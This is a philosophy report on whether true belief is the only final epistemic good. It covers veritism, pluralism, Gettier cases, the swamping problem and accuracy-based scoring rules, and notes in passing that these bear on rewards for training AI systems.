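# Is True Belief the Only Final Epistemic Good? Veritism, Pluralism and the Objectives Given to AI

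## What does it mean to call something a final epistemic good?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. Within it, the theory of epistemic value asks which states of mind are worth having from the standpoint of someone who wants to find things out. The usual candidates are true belief, justified belief, knowledge and understanding. According to veritism, true (or accurate) belief is the fundamental epistemic good, and the others get their epistemic value from it. Opponents of veritism hold that knowledge or understanding is the fundamental good, or that there are several. The dispute is mostly recent, though it grew out of a question in Plato. It now also matters in practice, because companies that train AI systems to answer questions and do research have to decide what to reward.

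In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares a man who knows the way to Larissa, a town in northern Greece, with a man who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take. Suppose the second man is guessing. He came to a fork and chose the left-hand road because he liked the look of it, whereas the first man has walked it many times. Both correctly believe that the left-hand road leads to Larissa, and both will arrive. Most people still feel that the experienced traveller is better off, but it is harder to say how. One advantage is practical, since he is less likely to turn back if the road bends unexpectedly. Another seems ethical, since he perhaps deserves some credit for getting it right. Or his belief might be better simply as a belief, apart from where it takes him or how it reflects on him. The theory of epistemic value is mainly about this last possibility.

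### Belief, justification, knowledge and understanding

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case, without implying doubt or reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives as examples the beliefs that one has a head and that there is a coffee mug on the desk. The two travellers believe outright that their road goes to Larissa, but people can also be more or less confident of something, as when a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70 percent. Such an estimate is not exactly true or false, but it can be closer to or further from what happens, so "accurate" describes it better than "true".

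A belief is justified when the believer holds it properly, though philosophers dispute what that requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes a man, William, who flips a coin and feels sure, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does, so his belief is true, but it is not justified. Internalists think justification depends only on factors inside the believer. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, for instance, hold that a belief is justified if and only if it fits the believer's evidence. Externalists think facts outside the believer can matter too. The externalist view that comes up most in debates about value is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight. Having good reasons for a belief is not enough if the believer does not base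 the belief on them. The same entry describes a woman, Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and comes to think it dangerous because she sees a black cat cross the street. She has justification available for her belief, but the belief is not justified because she does not base it on that evidence.

A justified belief can be false, but knowledge is factive, meaning that only truths can be known. Nobody knew that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US presidential election, because she lost, even though many people said beforehand that they knew she would. Knowledge requires at least truth and belief and, on most accounts, justification. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that these three are not enough. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will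 get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has strong evidence for it, but he does not know it, because it is true only by luck.

Philosophers call examples of this sort Gettier cases, although the Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave one around 770. In his example, a man looking for water runs towards a mirage and finds real water there under a rock. Epistemologists have since proposed many extra conditions to exclude the luck, but none has won general acceptance, and some epistemologists have given up on breaking knowledge into parts. Gettier cases matter for questions of value because they separate knowledge from justified true belief, so explaining why justification is good does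 not yet explain why knowledge is good.

Understanding has a different kind of object. It is a grasp of how the facts of a subject depend on and explain one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, while having no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand even the spilling of a coffee cup, she has to connect it with something else, such as her knee knocking the table. A third traveller might understand the roads around Larissa in this way. She could explain why the left-hand road goes there and the other does not, and work out a detour if a bridge were down. Feeling that one understands is different from understanding, since a conspiracy theory can also produce that feeling. Philosophers disagree about whether everything in a person's understanding of a subject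 has to be true. They also neglected the topic for a long time, even though epistemology takes its name from the Greek *episteme*. *The Value of Understanding* (Grimm 2011) reports that several scholars think the Greek word meant something nearer to understanding than to knowledge.

### Instrumental, final and fundamental value

Something has final value when it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value when it produces, or tends to produce, something else of value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the examples of cash hidden in a mattress, which is good only for what it can buy, and health, which helps people get other things but which most people think is good even if nothing further comes of it. Many things, including health, have both kinds of value.

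Final value is different from intrinsic value, which a thing has because of what it is like in itself. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* repeats, is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. People value it for its own sake, and more than an exact replica, though the two differ only in who owned them. True belief is arguably similar. Whether the traveller's belief is true depends on where the road goes, so if his true belief has final value, it has that value partly because of something outside him.

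*Veritism and ways of deriving epistemic value* (Sjölin Wirling 2022) says that a thing has fundamental epistemic value just in case the epistemic value of something else cannot fully explain its own. All other epistemic value is derivative. Good eyesight, for example, has derivative value as a means to true beliefs. The appreciation of beauty seems to derive its value differently. Sylvan, in *Veritism Unswamped*, starts from the philosopher G. E. Moore's remark that it is good to appreciate beautiful things. Appreciating them is good only because beauty is good; there is no merit in appreciating trash. Yet appreciation is hardly a means to beauty, because admiring a painting does not bring more beautiful paintings into the world. Appreciation therefore seems to be good for its own sake, even though its value derives from the value of beauty. A love of truth might derive its value from truth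 in the same way.

Authors use these words differently. Pritchard (2021), in *In Defence of Veritism*, treats a fundamental epistemic good as one that is non-instrumentally valuable from the epistemic point of view. Elsewhere, as Greco (2021) explains in *Pritchard's Case for Veritism*, he has reserved "final" for what is valuable for its own sake independently of any particular point of view. On those definitions, any epistemic good that is not fundamental must be instrumental, which leaves no room for a case like Moore's. Perrine, in *Conceptions of Epistemic Value*, also applies "final" within the epistemic point of view. Sass, in *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance*, uses "basic" to mean fundamental and, like Sylvan, allows that something can have final value without being basic. *Duncan Pritchard on the Epistemic Value of Truth* (2022) presents Pritchard's doctrine as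 the claim that only true belief has final value.

In this report, a final epistemic good is something good for its own sake by epistemic standards. A fundamental epistemic good is one whose epistemic value is not explained by that of another epistemic good. Every fundamental epistemic good is therefore final, but some final ones may not be fundamental. This means a veritist can deny that true belief is the only *final* epistemic good, as long as they accept that it is the only *fundamental* one. Sylvan, for example, is a veritist who thinks that some ways of valuing truth are also good for their own sake.

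### Epistemic value and the value of the epistemic

"Epistemic value" is ambiguous, and Pritchard thinks the ambiguity has done real damage. He explains it with an example from the philosopher Peter Geach. A red fly is a fly and is red, but a big fly is only big for a fly. If "epistemic" works like "red", a thing with epistemic value is both epistemic and valuable, and its value can be of any kind, including practical, ethical or aesthetic. Pritchard calls this the value of the epistemic. If "epistemic" works like "big", the phrase refers to a special kind of value, goodness by the standards of inquiry, and he reserves "epistemic value" for that.

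The experienced traveller shows why it helps to separate epistemic value from the value of the epistemic. His steadiness when the road bends is worth having because he wants to reach Larissa, so it belongs to the value of the epistemic. Pritchard reads Plato's puzzle about knowledge as concerning this broader kind of value, because Socrates answers that knowledge stays put while mere opinion tends to run away. The credit the traveller deserves also belongs there, if it is the credit due to any skilful success, such as hitting a target in archery. None of this settles whether his belief is better than the guesser's by the standards of inquiry alone.

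Ernest Sosa compares epistemic standards with the standards people apply to coffee. Within the coffee domain, people judge beans, grinders and machines by whether they lead to delicious coffee. Delicious coffee is the fundamental good of that domain, and nobody has to show that it matters to anything else. Shooting is similarly organised around the good shot, and a critic can be expert in such a domain without seeing any wider value in it. Sjölin Wirling adds the example of chess, where a move is good if it helps to bring about checkmate, but it remains an open question whether even the most brilliant move has any value outright. Sosa thinks the epistemic domain is insulated in the same way, so truth can be its fundamental good whether or not truth has any value outside it. In more recent work, he concludes that truth is not in itself substantially valuable. Pritchard also accepts the insulation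 and has written that truth could be the fundamental epistemic good and have no general value.

Perrine objects that if epistemic value is like value in chess, then a person who does not care about it is making no mistake, any more than someone who is bored by chess. He thinks this person would be making a mistake, and concludes that epistemic value must be a kind of real value. Greco also doubts the comparison with coffee, because truth seems to him more like a moral good. Sosa's picture still has the clear advantage of letting philosophers work out how epistemic goods depend on one another without first settling whether truth matters. But the result gives nobody a reason to pursue those goods, so someone choosing an aim for an inquirer, whether a student or a machine, would have to find that reason elsewhere.

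### The four positions

With the terms in place, the main answers to the question of what is fundamental are short.

- Veritism holds that true or accurate belief is the only fundamental epistemic good; Alvin Goldman, Marian David and, in his later work, Pritchard defend it.
- Timothy Williamson, Alan Millar and Christoph Kelp give that place to knowledge.
- Catherine Elgin gives it to understanding.
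- Epistemic value pluralists, among them Jonathan Kvanvig, Greco and Michael DePaul, hold that there are several fundamental epistemic goods, none reducible to the others.

A veritist can agree that knowledge, understanding and respect for evidence all have epistemic value, as long as each gets that value from its relation to truth. This report follows Pritchard in using "veritism" for this general view. Goldman used the name for a narrower doctrine, on which the goal is to have as many true beliefs as possible.

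Some rivals of veritism still give truth an important role. Those who take knowledge to be the fundamental good still require truth, because only truths can be known. Pluralists can accept even more of veritism. Pritchard divides the traditional view into a conceptual claim, that a thing counts as epistemic because of its relation to truth, and a claim about value, that truth is the only fundamental good of the domain. He thinks the two claims belong together. Greco grants the conceptual claim for the sake of argument but rejects the claim about value, because being a means to truth is only one way of being related to it. Elgin departs much further from veritism, since on her account some falsehoods can contribute to understanding.

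Until about 2000 veritism had few declared opponents. In 2001 Marian David collected quotations to show how widely epistemologists held it, including some from Roderick Chisholm, William Alston, Alvin Plantinga and Sosa. Pritchard thinks Sosa no longer belongs on that list, and in *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism* Sosa rejects the claim that all epistemic goods are good only as means of promoting truth. Books by Williamson in 2000 and Kvanvig in 2003 helped to break the consensus. By 2021 Pritchard was writing that the profession took the failure of veritism for granted, and he called for a return to it. A year later, Sjölin Wirling called veritism a popular view that many epistemologists assume without saying so. Both support their descriptions with lists of names, not surveys, and the lists are compatible because veritism is no longer the consensus but still has many adherents.

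## Why think that true belief is the only one?

The simplest argument for veritism starts from how people find things out. They look for evidence, prefer reliable instruments and check their work, and all of this seems good from the standpoint of inquiry. Veritism can explain the value of all these habits in the same way, since each helps people to believe what is true. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm (2012) say in *Getting it Right* that we want our beliefs to be rational, justified or based on good evidence only because we think this makes them more likely to be true. The experienced traveller's memories of the road to Larissa are good evidence because people who go by such memories usually arrive. If someone moved the roads every night, the same memories would be worthless as evidence, however vivid they were.

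### Truth as the explanation

This explanation appeals to philosophers who disagree about much else. Gélineau (2025) points out in *The true, the good and the justified* that both internalists and externalists can hold that a belief is justified when the believer forms it in a way conducive to truth. That would explain what is wrong with wishful thinking, even when it makes someone happy. Even Laurence BonJour, who once held that beliefs get their justification from cohering with one another, said that any justification that did not lead towards truth would be irrelevant to cognition.

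In the case of evidence there is even a proof, by Alvin Goldman and Moshe Shaked. It concerns someone who updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and who knows how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. She can expect to move closer to the truth unless she is already certain or the evidence is equally likely either way. Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, illustrates the setting with a diagnostic test. Suppose a doctor is 40 percent confident that a patient has a disease, and the test comes back positive for 80 percent of people who have it and 20 percent of people who don't. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises her confidence to about 73 percent and a negative one lowers it to about 14 percent. If the patient is ill, her confidence in the illness rises on average from 40 to about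 61 percent. If the patient is well, her confidence in that rises on average from 60 to about 74 percent. The test therefore brings her closer to the truth on average whether or not the patient is ill, although a single result can still mislead her.

Truth may not be the only thing that could explain why care and good instruments are valuable. Richard Feldman thinks that epistemic success consists in following one's evidence, and he sees no epistemic merit in a true belief reached by a bad inference. On a view like his, they could be valuable because they help people gather evidence and follow it. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm reply by asking what evidence is. If it is whatever reliably indicates the truth, the explanation still depends on truth. Feldman and Earl Conee say instead, roughly, that evidence supports a belief when the belief is part of a coherent explanation of the person's experiences.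 But a paranoid conspiracy theorist can have a perfectly coherent explanation too, and it is hard to say what is wrong with his sort of coherence without mentioning truth. This is a good reply to the coherence account, but it is weaker against someone who takes evidential support as basic, without explaining it further, since the veritist does not explain the epistemic value of truth either.

Another difficulty is that a bad belief sometimes has good results. A student might believe, against all her evidence, that she is brilliant at chemistry, and therefore study hard and learn hundreds of truths. If a belief is justified whenever it promotes true belief, hers is justified, which seems absurd. Selim Berker has pressed objections of this kind. Gélineau answers that they depend on treating true belief as something to maximize, as some ethical theories treat happiness. A veritist can instead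 say that a belief is justified when the way the person formed it makes that very belief likely to be true, and the student's belief fails this test. Even so, Gélineau concludes that the value of truth explains only some of the norms for belief, and that others come, independently of that value, from the proper functioning of the mechanisms by which people form and revise beliefs.

### Owing value to truth without being a means to it

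The argument so far depends on the assumption that if evidence is good because of truth, it must be good as a means to truth. Greco thinks the case for veritism fails here. Something can also be related to truth by having truth as a part, as knowledge does, by aiming at truth, as justified belief plausibly does, or by coming from a love of truth. Its value need not then depend on its producing true beliefs. However, some relations to truth plainly confer no epistemic value. If someone wins $100 by correctly guessing the number of marbles in a jar, the prize depends on a true guess, but the money is not an epistemic good.

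Greco illustrates the point about motives with an example from Linda Zagzebski. Suppose the sound of a human voice eased sick people's pain, but nobody knew this. Chatting near a sick person would do some good, but we would think better of someone who brought the same relief out of compassion. Zagzebski suggests that a love of truth adds value to inquiry in a similar way.

Greco concludes that knowledge and justified belief are fundamental goods alongside truth. Whether that follows depends on what veritists claim. Greco's examples are a serious problem for Pritchard's (2019) view, in *Intellectual virtues and the epistemic value of truth*, that everything except truth has only instrumental epistemic value. Other veritists claim less. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm point out that a veritist can allow knowledge to have non-instrumental value, because true belief is one of its components. Sass also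 allows that knowledge might get its value from being partly constituted by truth. On this version, Greco's examples show new ways for other things to get their value from truth, and truth is still the only source.

This seems the better way to state veritism, but then only some epistemic goods can be easily explained as guides to truth. For the rest, the veritist has to show that all their value comes from truth. Compassion is an awkward model for that, because many people think it is good in its own right, and not only because relief from suffering is good. If a love of truth is also good in its own right, then Greco is right that there is more than one final epistemic good.

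### The argument from parsimony

Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *In Defense of Veritistic Value Monism*, argues that pluralists bear the burden of proof because a theory with one fundamental value is simpler than a theory with several. Pluralists could meet that burden by finding an epistemic good that truth could not explain, but Ahlstrom-Vij examines the most promising candidates and doubts that any of them succeeds. Sass gives a reason to prefer fewer fundamental values: they explain other things without being explained themselves, and this may count especially heavily against a theory.

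Long lists also raise the question of what belongs on them. Jonathan Kvanvig's includes knowledge, understanding, wisdom, rationality, justification and "sense-making", all of which he regards as cognitive successes. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm ask why psychological comfort is not on the list too. A veritist can answer that comfort does not lead to truth, but this answer is not open to Kvanvig, because he does not require the goods on his list to be connected with truth or with one another. The objection is fair to Kvanvig, but it doesn't apply to a pluralist like Greco, who is willing to require that every epistemic good be suitably related to truth.

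Simplicity supports veritism less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, any form of monism can claim it, so it gives no reason to choose truth over knowledge as the only final good. Second, it is unclear what simplicity is evidence of. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm say that monists need not treat it as a fundamental epistemic value, since it might be useful only because simple theories are easier to handle. If so, simplicity is a reason to work with monism but hardly a reason to think it true. It could reasonably break a tie if veritism explained the various epistemic goods as well as its rivals do.

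Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm themselves think that truth fails to explain one epistemic good, the grasp of how things depend on one another. An experienced fire investigator can walk through a burnt house and see how the causes fitted together, even when they are too complicated to put into propositions. In such a case her grasp of the causes is not a belief, but she has still got something right. They therefore propose accuracy monism, the view that the fundamental epistemic good is accuracy, or "getting it right". True belief is one kind of accuracy, and this kind of grasp is another.

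Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm expect the complaint that their view is pluralism in disguise, and answer with an analogy from the philosophy of mind. Functionalists think that many kinds of creature could have minds, each in its own way, without thinking that mind is a separate substance from matter. Similarly, they argue, there can be many ways of getting things right and only one basic kind of success. But they also say that accuracy has no value beyond that of its specific kinds, just as being a good spouse has no value beyond being faithful, supportive and so on. If so, accuracy does not explain why true belief or the investigator's grasp is good, and each is a fundamental good, as pluralists say. Sass seems right to list Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm among the challengers to veritism. The various goods do have getting it right in common, but a pluralist could accept that too.

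### Counting truths and errors

If true belief is the good, we should be able to say when someone has more of it. Goldman calls this quantity "truth-possession". A person who raises her confidence in a proposition from 0.40 to 0.80 gains truth-possession if the proposition is true and loses it if the proposition is false. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, sets out the fuller scheme from Goldman's *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). Only questions that interest the person count, which is one way of giving some truths more weight than others. For each such question, the value of her belief state is her degree of belief in the true answer. In a simpler version for outright belief, believing the truth scores 1, suspending judgement 0.5 and rejecting the truth 0.

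Goldman wants to assess social practices, such as relying on testimony, so he averages these values over a group and then over many uses of the practice. In one of his examples, four people's average degree of belief in something true rises from 0.55 to 0.75. He credits the practice with this increase, even though one person's degree of belief falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

Counting only true beliefs would be a poor measure, since a person could get the highest count by believing everything. William James made this point in *The Will to Believe* (1896), where he wrote "We must know the truth; and we must avoid error" and insisted that these are two separate laws. Babic (2025) explains in a review of Richard Pettigrew's book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* that a person can avoid all error by believing nothing, but she will then never learn anything. James thought people worried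 too much about error, and compared them to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever rather than risk a single wound.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) shows how to combine the two aims in one calculation. Suppose a true belief has value R, a false belief has value −W, and suspending judgement has value 0. If someone's credence, or degree of confidence, in a proposition is p, the expected value of believing it is pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive exactly when p is greater than W/(R + W). If a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good, she should believe whatever she thinks more than two-thirds likely. If R is 2 and W is 3, the threshold is 0.6. Two people who weigh errors differently could therefore have the same evidence and the same credence of 0.65, and one could believe while the other suspends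 judgement, without either making a mistake. Goldman's scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 weigh the two aims equally and put the threshold at one half.

Veritists have to choose these weights, and they can't derive them from the claim that true belief is good. It would be harsh to call this pluralism, since both aims concern whether beliefs are true. But it means two veritists can agree completely about what is valuable and still disagree about what to believe.

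The sum also conflicts with the familiar norm that rational beliefs must always be consistent. Suppose again that W is 2 and R is 1. Believing two things that cannot both be true then scores −1 at best, so it is always better to suspend judgement on both. In this case, truth explains why consistency is good. But in a lottery with a hundred tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99 percent chance of losing, which is above the threshold of two-thirds. A person who follows the sum will therefore believe of every ticket that it will lose. Those hundred beliefs cannot all be true, yet she is certain to score 97 (99 truths minus 2 for the error). A veritist can accept that a little inconsistency is worth it. Someone who thinks that rational beliefs must always be consistent will conclude that truth does not fully explain why consistency matters.

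### Scoring degrees of confidence

Degrees of confidence avoid the choice between believing and suspending judgement, but the rule for scoring them must be chosen carefully. Goldman's measure sets the value of a credence equal to the confidence it assigns to the truth, and this rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster's real credence in rain is 0.8. If she reports 0.8, she expects a score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she reports that rain is certain, she expects 0.80. She therefore expects to score better by claiming, or having, a certainty that her evidence does not support.

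The Brier penalty avoids this by squaring the distance between the credence and the truth. For a credence x in a proposition, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. If the forecaster reports 0.8, she now expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she reports 1, the penalty is 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, so she expects 0.20.

| Reported credence in rain | Expected score on Goldman's measure (higher is better) | Expected Brier penalty (lower is better) |
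|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The result does not depend on the number 0.8. If her real credence is p and she reports x, her expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

Her report does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so her expected penalty is lowest when she reports her real credence. A scoring rule is called proper if people expect their best score from reporting their real probability, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. This property also makes such rules natural candidates for rewards in training AI systems.

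In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used scores of this general kind to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.4 that it won't, which add up to more than 1. Her total Brier penalty will be 0.20 if it rains and 1.00 if it stays dry. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, it would be 0.18 or 0.98, so she would be more accurate either way. Later mathematicians and philosophers proved that, for any continuous, strictly proper rule, credences that break the laws of probability are less accurate in every possible state of the world than some alternative that obeys them, while credences that obey the laws have no alternative that is more accurate in every state. For the veritist, this is the best example of the explanatory argument, because it derives a norm of coherence from the value of accuracy.

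This argument depends on measuring accuracy in the right way. Suppose that exactly one of three possibilities must be true. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between each credence and the truth, someone who gave each possibility a credence of one-third would have a total penalty of 4/3. Someone who gave all three a credence of zero would have a penalty of only 1, even though she had ruled out everything that could happen. The Brier penalty squares each distance, so the totals become 2/3 and 1, and the first person correctly gets the lower penalty. But the veritist needs a reason for squaring other than that it gives the desired answer.

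Joyce argued in 2009 that the measure should be strictly proper because every coherent set of credences is the uniquely rational response to some possible evidence. That may be true, but it relies on a view about how to respond to evidence, which is one of the things truth was supposed to explain. Pettigrew and Williams have a more promising argument, which needs no prior view about evidence. It starts from Frank Ramsey's remark that if a man will always think the same way about yellow toadstools, the best confidence for him to have that one is unwholesome is generally the proportion of them that are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* explains that a version of this idea, together with continuity and the assumption that scores for single propositions add up, leaves only strictly proper measures.

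Coherence is a modest requirement, since a person can have coherent credences while ignoring nearly everything she has seen. To explain why credences should fit the evidence, veritists have given separate accuracy arguments for different principles, including the rule for updating on new information. Christopher Meacham objects that these arguments use different decision rules, which might be incompatible. He also doubts that all of those rules concern only truth.

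James's problem also arises here. Babic notes that a credence of 0.9 is a gamble, with a Brier penalty of 0.01 if the proposition is true and 0.81 if it is false, whereas a credence of 0.5 gets 0.25 either way. A proper score does not settle how much of this risk to take, because anyone with coherent credences expects their own to score best. Pettigrew therefore lets people's attitudes to risk determine which credences they may start with before they have any evidence. A cautious person should spread her confidence evenly over the possibilities, and a bolder one may begin with strong opinions. Any coherent starting point is permissible under some attitude to risk, even starting out so confident of a wild conspiracy theory that one remains confident after updating correctly on the evidence. Pettigrew replies that acting on such a belief may be objectionable in practice, but Babic would have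 liked him to say more about whether the belief itself is epistemically bad. A veritist who thinks it is will need more than the value of accuracy to explain why.

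## If a belief is already true, what does justification add?

Socrates answers the puzzle about the road to Larissa by comparing true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which run away unless someone ties them up. A true opinion does as much good as knowledge while it stays, but it tends not to stay. Working out the reason for it ties it down and turns it into knowledge, so the experienced traveller is less likely to turn back at a bend.

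Olsson (2011) points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that Plato explains this stability through the theory that learning is recollection, which a modern reader could not accept. Even with a better explanation, stability would only partly answer the question. If the road runs straight, the guesser arrives just as the man with knowledge does, so stability makes no difference. A belief can also be stable for bad reasons. The guesser might be too stubborn to turn back, and his belief would be no better for that. So stability usually makes knowledge more useful, but it does not make it better simply as a belief.

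### Two cups of coffee

The modern version of the puzzle, from Zagzebski's *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, compares two equally large and equally delicious cups of coffee. One comes from a machine that nearly always makes excellent coffee, and the other from a machine that usually makes bad coffee but made a good cup this time. There seems to be no reason to prefer the first cup. Zagzebski adds that a beautiful garden is no less beautiful if an unreliable gardener planted it. Reliability has no value of its own, since a tap that drips reliably is no better for it. A reliable coffee machine is good because good coffee is good, but its reliability does not make the coffee any better. If true beliefs are like cups of coffee, forming a true belief reliably does not make it any better.

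The value of a method is different from the value of its results. Jones (1997), in *Why Do We Value Knowledge?*, compares forming beliefs to crossing a river. A traveller who wants to arrive safely will take the ferry rather than be shot across from a cannon, but a traveller who lands unharmed from the cannon is just as safely across. Similarly, if one method gives 51 percent true beliefs and another, otherwise equal, gives 49 percent, everyone should use the first. This does not explain why a true belief from the first method should be worth more than a true belief from the second. Jones thinks the difficulty is the same if the figures are 99 percent and 1 percent.

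Other merits in the source of a true belief would not make the belief more valuable either, just as coffee tastes no better when the machine that made it is a valuable antique. Zagzebski concludes that the extra value of knowledge must lie in the state of knowing itself. She models knowing on an act that gets credit from its motive, rather than on a product separate from the machine that made it.

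### Three claims that conflict

Jonathan Kvanvig named this the swamping problem in 2003, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of justification. The most discussed version comes from Pritchard (2011), in *What is the swamping problem?*. Slightly simplified, it consists of three claims:

1. True belief is the only fundamental epistemic good, and anything else has epistemic value only as a means to true belief.
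2. If something is valuable only as a means to a further good, it adds no value once that good is present.
3. Knowledge is epistemically better than mere true belief.

Suppose both travellers truly believe that the left-hand road leads to Larissa, but one knows it and the other is guessing. If the knower's state is better, something other than truth must make it better, and the obvious candidate is justification. By claim 1, justification is good only as a means to true belief. The knower already has the true belief, so by claim 2 his justification adds nothing. The same goes for anything else that separates knowledge from true belief, so knowing is no better than guessing correctly, which contradicts claim 3.

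There are two ways to reject claim 1. A pluralist, or someone who takes knowledge to be the fundamental good, can say that truth is not the only one. But this gives up the main attraction of veritism, which was that truth explained why people want good evidence and reliable instruments. Alternatively, a veritist can keep truth as the only fundamental good and deny that everything else is a means to it. Sylvan (2013) takes this second option in *Truth Monism Without Teleology*, though Pritchard's definition of "fundamental" rules it out. The veritist then needs a convincing account of how justification gets its value from truth in some other way, and Sylvan doubts that simple reliabilists can give one. A brain lesion might give someone a reliable way of forming beliefs without her knowing it, and it is hard to see her good luck as a form of respect for truth.

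Claim 2 seems harder to deny, because denying it looks like counting the same value twice. If someone wins a boat in a lottery, she can throw the ticket away once she has the boat and be no worse off. Kvanvig makes the general point in *The Swamping Problem Redux* that joining one valuable thing to another does not always make a more valuable whole.

Anyone who gives up claim 3 must say that the guesser is as well off, epistemically, as the man who knows the way. Carter and Rupert, in *Epistemic Value in the Subpersonal Vale*, describe one person who works through a proof that a formula is a theorem and another who says it is one because she likes the font. It is odd to think that neither is in a better epistemic position. Jones observes that we don't applaud people for guessing correctly, and that we come to distrust people who keep guessing. Crispin Sartwell avoids the comparison by arguing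 that knowledge is just true belief, but few epistemologists agree. Jones takes it as obvious that a true belief caused by a blow from a cricket bat would not be knowledge.

There are less drastic ways to give up claim 3. Pritchard considers the possibility that knowledge has extra value that is not epistemic, for instance because it is a kind of achievement. Dutant's *In Defence of Swamping* (2013) argues that knowledge only seems to be better. Dutant borrows an example from Christian Piller, in which someone may choose between a large and a small pile of lottery tickets after the draw. The small pile happens to contain the winning ticket, so it is better, but she should choose the large pile because, from what she can tell, it is more likely to contain the winner. Dutant suggests that, similarly, a person who knows something believes as she ought to, given what she knows, and people mistake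 this for the belief's having greater value. Carter, Jarvis and Rubin argue in *Knowledge and the Value of Cognitive Ability* that even if we give up claim 3, knowledge would still deserve a central place in epistemology because of its connection with cognitive abilities, which are valuable.

### Why reliabilists are not the only ones in trouble

The swamping problem can arise for theories of justification other than reliabilism, although many of the early papers used it against reliabilism and the coffee machines make it look specific to that view. None of the three claims is about reliable processes. The problem comes from an assumption about why justification is good, and philosophers can share that assumption while disagreeing completely about what justification is.

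Laurence BonJour, whose early theory based justification on coherence, concluded that justification had "only an instrumental value, not an intrinsic one". Jones also quotes Paul Moser, who held the rival view that justification rests on foundations but similarly tied it to the goal of truth. If strong evidence is good only because it leads to truth, then a true belief based on strong evidence is no better than the same belief reached by guessing. This problem remains even if the believer can see her own evidence, because that changes what justification consists in but not why we want it. According to Kvanvig, the problem even affects theories designed to account for value, such as the view that the concept of knowledge exists to identify reliable sources of information.

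Pritchard goes further and thinks the problem faces everyone who takes true belief to be the only fundamental epistemic good. Sylvan seems right that this is too broad, because a veritist can reject the second half of claim 1. But the problem does face every view on which justification is good *only* as a means to truth, including the views of many reliabilists and many of their internalist opponents.

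### Three value problems

Claim 3 compares knowledge only with mere true belief. Explaining why knowledge is better than mere true belief is the primary value problem, which is essentially Plato's. The secondary value problem is to explain why knowledge is better than anything that falls short of it, including the justified true belief of Gettier's job applicant, Smith, who was right by luck about the coins. If knowledge is better than a true guess because it is justified, that solves the primary problem but not the secondary one, because Smith's belief was also justified.

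The tertiary value problem is to explain why knowledge is better in kind, not just in degree, than anything that falls short of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the value of knowledge points out that if epistemic value rose gradually from a wild guess to complete certainty, it would be strange for philosophers to have paid so much attention to knowledge, which would be only one point on the scale.

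Some philosophers doubt that all of these are real problems. In 1985 Mark Kaplan argued that excluding Gettier cases does nothing to advance inquiry, which suggests that Smith lacks nothing worth having. Olsson replies, drawing on Kaplan's own paper, that anyone who knows Smith is relying on a false assumption can criticise his argument, so a person whose belief does not depend on such an assumption is better protected against criticism. That protection is a real advantage, but it seems mainly social and might not make the belief epistemically better.

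The swamping problem is an obstacle to solving the primary problem. Carter, Jarvis and Rubin (2013) say in *Knowledge* that we must first show that knowledge *could* be better than true belief, and then explain why it *is* better. The same obstacle arises for the secondary problem if the condition that excludes luck is also good only as a means to truth. Smith's belief is already true, so by claim 2 adding the missing condition would not improve it.

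### Does the argument prove too much?

Claim 2, which Pritchard calls the swamping thesis, went largely unchallenged until J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis attacked it in 2012. They pointed out that the lottery example works just as well for a losing ticket. Before the draw, the ticket is valuable as a means to a boat. Once it loses, someone with the ticket but no boat is no better off than someone with neither. Anyone who accepts the swamping thesis should therefore accept a parallel thesis, that something valuable only as a means to a further good adds no value once that good has failed to appear.

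Now apply both principles to belief. If V stands for epistemic value, and justification is good only as a means to truth, then

V(true and justified) = V(true)

V(false and justified) = V(false).

Carter and Jarvis argue that the swamping thesis leads to an absurd conclusion. Because every belief is either true or false, justification would never add epistemic value to any belief.

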